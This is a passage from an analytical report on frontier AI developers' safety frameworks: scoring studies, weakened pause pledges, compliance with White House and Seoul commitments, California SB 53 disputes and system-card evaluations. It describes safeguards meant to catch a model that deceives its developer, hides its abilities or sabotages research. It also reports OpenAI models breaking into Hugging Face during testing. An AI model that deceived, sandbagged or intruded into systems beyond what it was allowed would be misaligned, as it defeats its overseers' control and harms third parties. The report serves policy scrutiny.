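No framework in the study states how likely a disaster would have to be before the company refused to accept the risk. A usable limit would combine a probability with a severity, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI gives a severity (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), as does xAI (more than a hundred deaths, or $1 billion in damage). Neither gives a probability, so a release with a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster and one with a one-in-a-million chance could both be consistent with the text. Meta scored highest on defining acceptable risk, with only 22%.

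Stelling and colleagues also found no company that set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a limit on the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its refusals) that succeed.

The frameworks are clearer about how the company makes a release decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, but executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. OpenAI lets its board reverse a decision, and only Naver, a South Korean internet company, matched its score on board oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. A veto may lower risk because the person holding it isn't one of the people shipping the product, but most of the frameworks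 don't establish such a veto.

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Scores for outside audits were somewhat higher. G42 promises an outside audit every year. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without finding out whether the steps kept risk low.

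Discretionary wording weakens many of the remaining promises. Stelling and colleagues graded how firmly each company commits to stopping when its safeguards fall short, and none scored above 50%. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which also allows it to leave the system on. Many capability thresholds are similarly vague, referring to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a partial exception. A model crosses it if it enables a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

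There is a reasonable case for some vagueness, since a precise threshold can be wrong. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, on the grounds that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early. It had also concluded that one of its original thresholds, for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own, didn't justify the safeguards attached to it. But the flexibility means outsiders can no longer work out from the text what the company will do.

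### What one clause rules out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, sets conditions for delaying a "highly capable" model, defined for now as one that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another clause covers the case in which competitors are close behind but are also being careful.

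| Situation once Anthropic has such a model | What the two clauses require |
|---|---|
| Clear lead, no strong safety argument | Delay, while the lead lasts |
| Clear lead, strong safety argument | No delay |
| Competitors have or will soon have one, and all can make a strong safety argument | Delay until Anthropic's protections match theirs |
| Competitors have or will soon have one, and at least one can't make a strong safety argument | No delay |
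| Evidence about competitors is unclear | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

The clauses rule out releases only in the first and third rows. Both rows depend on good evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic says it often won't have. The third also requires every close competitor to be careful. If there were four close competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. In a close race, the clauses therefore probably wouldn't require a delay.

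Anthropic also judges for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether its safety argument is strong and whether its lead is significant. An outsider who saw the company release such a model without a convincing safety argument could rarely show that it had broken the promise.

Anthropic would still have other duties, which would make a reckless release more awkward but not forbid it. It would have to publish its reasoning, and if the decision relied heavily on the argument that competitors create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve it.

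Anthropic makes a firmer promise about weapons in the same policy. Once a model crosses the lower of the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep filters at least as robust as its first generation, whatever competitors do. That rules out releasing such a model with weaker filters, and outside testers could at least partly check this. The policy is most definite here, where Anthropic is promising to keep protections it already had.

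### How the promises changed

Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in stages, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards global catastrophe. The second, in 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct them.

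Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that language. It moved the more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them mainly if other developers do or if it has a clear lead, whereas under the old policy it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were lax.

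Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that its newest model did not cross the threshold but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing looks bad, although Anthropic published a report on that model's sabotage risk anyway.

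In exchange, Anthropic promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and a list of safety goals it will grade itself against. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. By 8 July the company was on version 3.4, its fifth in under five months, so predictions based on the text may soon be out of date. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, so California's penalty for developers that violate their own frameworks probably doesn't apply to most of these pledges.

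OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its framework. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match competitors, but having stronger safeguards than a competitor gives little protection if the competitor has almost none. OpenAI's first framework also promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues list the lack of such an effort as a gap in the current framework.

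Google DeepMind made its framework less specific in 2025. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils involved in oversight, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also weakened a promise that the company's safety arguments "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". According to Stelling and colleagues, the new version also lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. They found no clear justification for these changes. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added earlier warning levels for less severe harm, but its thresholds are still qualitative.

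Meta's revision is harder to classify. Under its 2025 framework, the threshold for stopping development applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario, so a model that matched what others offered might not count. The April 2026 replacement also covers a model whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. It adds a category for loss of control over AI and some numerical test scores for hacking, but none for chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless counts Meta among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause.

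xAI's changes are easier to judge. Its draft of February 2025 committed it to outside testing of its safeguards, and the final version in August said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The final version also left out specific capability thresholds from the draft. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

### Learning, or moving the goalposts

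Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company might not reduce the danger. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument depends on how much a careful developer's presence at the frontier improves what other companies do, which nobody has measured well. Every developer can also make the same argument about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before competition had fully tested it.

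It also argues that softer consequences for crossing a threshold could produce franker reports. If crossing one triggers a very costly safeguard or a pause, the people who judge the test results have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. This incentive is a serious problem for any framework in which a company judges its own models. But a frank report of high risk is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the new policy leaves that decision mostly with the same executives.

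Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that the change makes a release with unacceptable risk more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that, for outsiders, the point of the old safety levels was to force the company to act even when acting was expensive, or else admit that it hadn't.

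The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the changes in wording are public and don't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

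Stelling and colleagues suggest that a published log of changes, with reasons, would help outsiders tell changes that reflect learning from changes that weaken commitments. Anthropic published both the log and the reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Reasons alone can't settle which kind a change is, because a company can also give a convincing explanation for weakening a commitment.

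The direction of the changes is more informative. Promises to pause mostly became looser or more conditional, while the frameworks came to cover more kinds of risk and, at Anthropic, to require more disclosure. If the companies were only correcting mistakes, we would expect some promises to pause to have become firmer and others looser. The companies weakened their more burdensome promises while expanding the easier ones, much as chemical companies under Responsible Care seem to have done most where safety was already in their interest. This pattern comes from only a handful of companies, and Meta's wider threshold doesn't quite fit it.

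Clauses about competitors also make each framework less useful on its own for predicting what a company like Anthropic or OpenAI will do near a threshold, because an outsider now has to know how well the company's competitors protect their models. The clauses can also allow one company to lapse because another has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is true, but it is mainly an argument for rules that bind all developers.

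### What a score for a text can't show

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their method, which is that it measures only whether a promise is present. A company could set a capability threshold far too high and still score well for having one, or promise an audit and choose a weak auditor. A company with few promises may have strong internal practices that it doesn't publish, perhaps because detailed commitments create legal risk. The researchers write that closing the gap between the median and 54% could make AI substantially safer "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but the scores can't show whether it does.

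Rankings change when graders consider evidence beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the framework texts, put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence such as safety research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right, but a customer who used the text scores to choose the safer developer would be relying on how each company writes its framework.

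Anthropic's revision shows how a score based on a framework's text could move in the wrong direction. If Williams and Freund are right that the company was unlikely to pause under the old policy, removing the promise to pause would lower its score on halting development without changing its behaviour, and outsiders would have a more accurate idea of what to expect.

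## Whether developers keep their written commitments

Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is specific enough to test and they have some evidence of what the company did. AI developers' commitments are often too vague to test, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Researchers and watchdog groups have still tried to check them, beginning with the promises that companies made to the White House from 2023 onward.

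### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by mid-2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and whether it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if it had itself published adequate evidence by 31 December 2024. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

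The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and none met all three of its indicators. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out at about 17%.)

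A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. A company might guard its weights well and reveal little about how, partly because the details could help a thief. For example, OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "Insider-Risk programs" among its protections for model weights. OpenAI may have created these programmes after 2024 or had them all along. If companies had in fact kept their promises in half of the cases scored zero, the true average would be about 77%.

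The points can also make a company look better than it is. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but the researchers couldn't tell whether members shared anything about risks there. Every company also reported what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

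The ranking fits a selection effect fairly well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments more closely. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether signing changed what any company did.

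The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague enough to reasonably read in different ways. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gives an example from 2024. The companies had promised incentives, or bug bounties, for outsiders to report flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher behind AI Lab Watch, pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied by running programmes that excluded jailbreaks. The companies could therefore keep the promise without paying anyone to find the flaws that mattered most for misuse.

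The Seoul commitment was easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework, so a company with no public framework had failed, whatever it did in private. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The grades partly reflect the group's own view of what a good framework should contain, but anyone could verify whether a company had published one by the deadline.

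### Reports that came late

Checking whether developers publish system cards on time also takes little judgement, because the release and publication dates are both public. Three releases in 2025 drew complaints.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April, after 22 days | Google called the release "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No separate system card | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
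| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August, after 42 days | A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI's explanation is the most convincing. The companies that signed in July 2023 limited their White House promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Wang and colleagues note. GPT-4.1 was no more capable overall than OpenAI's best reasoning models, so the promise to publish a report probably didn't cover it. However, each company decides for itself which of its models count as frontier.

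Google's defense that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release is weaker. The model led prominent public rankings when it came out, ordinary users could try it within days, and the White House text has no exception for experiments. But the text also sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it still kept its promise by publishing a report three weeks later. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the release, and the company replied that it was meeting them.

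xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, and the Seoul text requires openness about how a company manages risk without setting a date for each model's report. The adviser's statement may well be true. But for six weeks outsiders had to take it on trust, while people were already using the model.

None of these cases clearly breaches a written promise, but that is due as much to how the promises are written as to how the companies behaved. Still, when a report is late, customers can't use it to decide whether to adopt the model at launch, and outside experts can't point out a bad test before the release. It is also harder to know whether the company finished its tests before deciding to release the model or afterwards.

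All three companies did better with later flagship models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google and xAI published theirs with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 that November. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a model's report no later than its release. The law also defines frontier models by a threshold of computing power rather than by the company's judgment. It exempts access that a company provides mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still try calling a release experimental, but this would be hard to defend for a product open to the public.

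### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework, and the first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

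OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about when the framework required safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research, and they apply when a company uses the model widely internally.

The Midas Project reads OpenAI's commitment as requiring the safeguards whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied to "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". But it wrote that it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group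 Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends almost entirely on what the clause means. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI almost certainly fell short. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote in the same system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal deployment would require.

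OpenAI's reading makes sense as a safety rule, because a model that hacks well but soon loses track of what it is doing probably couldn't escape or carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But this reading still required OpenAI to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted, "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

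The results in the system card are mixed. The US government's testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks on networks. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI also concluded that the model fell short of a mid-career research engineer. An expert could reasonably have judged that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, but these tests could hardly rule out that it was.

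OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each ability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that rating out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

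The Midas Project seems to have the better case on the wording, though OpenAI's account of the clause's purpose is plausible. The timing weakens OpenAI's case, because it wrote that it had "recently realized" the problem and explained its preferred meaning in the same document that announced the release. A company that finds its own rule unclear can rewrite it before the next release, as SB 53 allows. A rule constrains a company much less when the company explains its meaning afterwards.

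The clause came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The intrusion suggests that the danger the clause addressed was real, but it involved other models, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers

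In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk and describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability, numbered one to three. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law again by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier for any of the three. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published ratings for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, remained the foundation of its approach.

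In the new framework's sections on analysing and accepting risk, OpenAI commits to using the tiers but doesn't mention publishing them. It says it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk. It estimates risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", so it could use another method. It also promises to "document" why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, which it could do in a confidential memo. On these passages alone, leaving the tiers out of a system card isn't clearly a breach. The Midas Project's case has to rest more on the framework's separate rules for reporting on models, and on SB 53's requirement to publish a summary of the risk assessments for each release.

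How much the omission matters also varies by risk, because OpenAI's other ratings give some of the same information.

| Risk | Tiers in the new framework | What the Preparedness Framework ratings already tell outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Nearly as much, because "High" and tier two have almost the same definition |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Nearly as much for chemistry and biology |
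| Harmful manipulation | None yet | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only about AI that improves itself |

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, for example, outsiders could work out that it probably belonged in tier three. They had no comparable way to judge the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The complaint is therefore strongest for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face intrusion had just brought to public attention.

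OpenAI's position on loss-of-control risks is difficult to defend. The company states in its framework that it currently estimates their severity and probability. If it made such an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 would seem to require a public summary, with or without a tier. If it made none, it apparently didn't follow its framework. OpenAI could reply that test results elsewhere in its system cards amount to a summary. But Forlini found no section in them that corresponded to any of the four categories, so an outsider would have had to assemble that summary from scattered results.

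### What California has done

In February a representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Since then, the state has announced no penalty under SB 53 for either alleged breach.

California has acted on the Hugging Face intrusion, although SB 53 did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued the company on 16 November. The suit's legal grounds are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

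Neither ground depends on SB 53, but the second also covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. The older laws may suit the state better because they allow it to ask a court to stop OpenAI's unsafe testing, while violating a framework carries only a fine.

The suit does concern written promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state proves this, it will be unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer's practice departed from its written policies. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

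The investigation also shows how hard it is to check a developer's conduct, even with legal powers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a watchdog group with only the published system cards can't expect to learn much about what happens inside the company.

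In August, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind, or it may have expected tougher rules to come anyway.

### Whether the law rewards vague rules

Both disputes began with commitments specific enough for an outsider to check. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards" for models with strong hacking abilities, the Midas Project would have had little basis for its accusation in February. xAI's promise that it "may" shut down a dangerous system is almost impossible to break. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that precise rules create legal risk that vague ones avoid.

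The fine alone is too small to discourage a company from making specific promises. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break a specific promise, and a 10% chance that the state would then impose the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected cost of making the promise is $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The fine also gives the company little reason to keep the promise, since the expected cost of breaking it is only $100,000.

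Bad publicity and larger lawsuits matter more. California is using OpenAI's public assurances as evidence that the company misled people, under a law much older than SB 53. So companies would have some reason to avoid detailed promises even without SB 53. SB 53 adds to that reason by making any departure from the framework, even a harmless one, a possible offence.

If legal duties make companies vaguer, the documents they write for regulators should be less precise than their voluntary ones. OpenAI's two frameworks partly fit this. Their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons are about equally precise. But OpenAI tied misalignment safeguards to a particular rating in the Preparedness Framework, while in the new framework's section on safety mitigations it promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" matched to the model's capability. OpenAI also describes the Preparedness Framework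 as covering practices that may go beyond what the law requires. California can therefore probably no longer enforce the clause that caused the trouble in February as part of the official framework, though OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in a separate document. This can be reasonable, since a company may want to experiment with ambitious safety rules without risking a lawsuit each time it revises one. OpenAI wrote its new framework to meet European requirements, so the February dispute may have had little to do with it. Two companies are also too few to establish a trend. But under this arrangement, the enforceable promises are a poor guide to how careful the company intends to be, and breaking the more demanding ones carries no legal penalty.

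A legislature can limit the problem by setting a minimum level of detail. SB 53 does this only loosely, by listing subjects that a framework must address. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring measurable tiers and giving the AI Office the unredacted framework, so a company can give the regulator details it doesn't publish. California could still require more detail, since Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state has yet to settle.

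Another remedy would be to interpret ambiguous wording in a safety framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to fix its clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, because it would have expected to lose a later dispute over what the clause meant. But courts tend to interpret laws narrowly when they impose penalties, so California's legislature would probably have to write the rule into the statute. It would also need to require a minimum level of detail, or companies could avoid ambiguity by promising almost nothing.

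## What evaluation reports show about a release

A developer's safety framework sets out its plans for its models, and a system card describes what it did with one of them. Anthropic's card for a model it released in September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages. That length may be a sign of care, but a company can also fill a card with tests whose results would never have changed its plans. A card supports the decision to release a model only if readers can follow the reasoning from the test results to that decision without taking the company's word at every step.

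### From a test to a decision

Connecting a test to a release decision takes five steps. The company runs a test that bears on the danger, publishes the result, compares it with a threshold it set beforehand, argues from the result to a level of risk, and makes a decision that follows from the argument. Suppose novices complete 30% of a laboratory task with a model's help and 25% without it. The gap means little unless the company said in advance how large a gap would worry it and explains why the task resembles making a weapon. If the company picks the threshold after seeing the score, it can nearly always find a reason to call the score acceptable.

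Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, is a useful example because Anthropic describes its tests at length. The chain breaks in different places for two of the dangers the card covers.

| Link | Help with new kinds of weapon | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Expert panels, a team exercise and two automated tests | Everyday use by staff; Anthropic skipped its older automated tests |
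| Result | Published | Partly published, with many internal measures redacted |
| Threshold set beforehand | Yes for the automated tests, but no cut-off for the experts' ratings | Yes |
| Argument from result to risk | Published; depends on expert judgement | Published; depends partly on redacted figures |
| Decision | Below the threshold, but extra safeguards anyway | Below the threshold |

The capability threshold for new weapons is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In one automated test, the model being tested designs RNA sequences given very little information about what they do. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 skilled people the same task, and the model beat Anthropic's first benchmark, the 75th percentile of their scores. It also passed the benchmark in the second test, on virus shells.

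Neither result settled the question, because Anthropic treats these tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence. It relied more on experts who had worked with the model and found it short of original ideas, too optimistic, and prone to mistakes only a specialist would catch. This is sensible, since a two-hour puzzle is very different from a weapons programme, but Anthropic doesn't say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. The biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and it is unclear whether a median of 3 would have crossed the threshold.

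In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic's next card. He describes its risk judgements as "a function of vibes" and asks how high a number would have had to be. But he thinks most of these judgements turn out well, and he agreed with the one on weapons.

Some of the September evidence pointed the other way. In the team exercise, biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease with the model's help. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists, yet graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart by their work. The model seems to have replaced some specialist knowledge, although the threshold concerns rarer talent than ordinary specialists. The expert panels also mostly used an earlier version of the model without its usual refusals, and Anthropic suspects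 that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. The released model may therefore be a little closer to the threshold than the panels' ratings suggest.

Anthropic kept the wider biology safeguards it had given the previous model, which partly protects against a wrong verdict. It went further with the lower weapons threshold, which covers known weapons, by assuming that the model has crossed it. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80, but no decision depended on those scores. When a company assumes that a model has crossed a threshold, the capability tests matter less than whether the safeguards work.

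Anthropic redacted many of the measurements behind its September verdict on automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic assesses by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic reports that it found no such doubling. It didn't run its older automated tests because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. In November METR published its own assessment, based on much more internal information, which according to Mowshowitz put the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is close enough to a doubling to make the redacted figures very important, though it doesn't show that the September verdict was wrong.

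### What reviews of disclosure measure

Most reviews check whether a card covers a topic, which provides little evidence about the later links in the chain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, covering models of many types and sizes. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, while about 65% included anything on safety evaluation, and often not much. The study then used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 models, including those of the leading developers. For each item, the graders voted on whether the information was detailed, only mentioned or absent.

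Most providers scored below 60%, but xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%. The biggest gap concerned deceptive behaviour, which was worth four points per model. The 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points.

xAI's high score is a reason for caution about these grades. Stelling and colleagues had given its framework only 5% for reducing risk, and xAI had published its report on Grok 4 six weeks late. The weights help explain how a company can score well despite this. Out of 100 points, a developer earns four for describing a model's architecture, four for describing all its risk mitigations, and one for the results of red teaming, in which people attack the model to find weaknesses. The grades also measure how complete a report is, not how safe the model is, so a detailed report that a model failed every jailbreak test would get full marks for that item.

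The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, uses information from developers and ranks xAI very differently. In the 2025 edition, xAI shared last place with 14 points out of 100, IBM led with 95, and the average fell to 40 from 58 the year before. Much of the index covers matters such as training data and how people use the models. Both rankings may be right, but a company can place near the top or at the bottom depending on what the graders count, so the amount it discloses is weak evidence of how safe its models are.

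In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and examined whether outsiders could check them. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% margin about half the time.

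These are mostly ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous-capability evaluations, and different settings can produce different scores without anybody being dishonest. Still, a score in a system card has probably not been checked by anyone outside the developer, and it would probably change somewhat if it were. Under STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, developers would report more of the missing detail. In their comparison of reporting tools, Reuel and colleagues rate STREAM's coverage as only partial and find that it has no means of monitoring what developers report.

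*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a smaller study, comes closest to examining whether published tests support the companies' claims. It compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The better ones let a reader follow the reasoning from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision. For example, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, and so released it with the stronger protections. The weaker ones gave a conclusion without the rule behind it. The comparison is one person's reading, with no scores and no second reader to check it. Still, it fits the September card, which has a long weapons section but no cut-off.

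### Testing by outsiders

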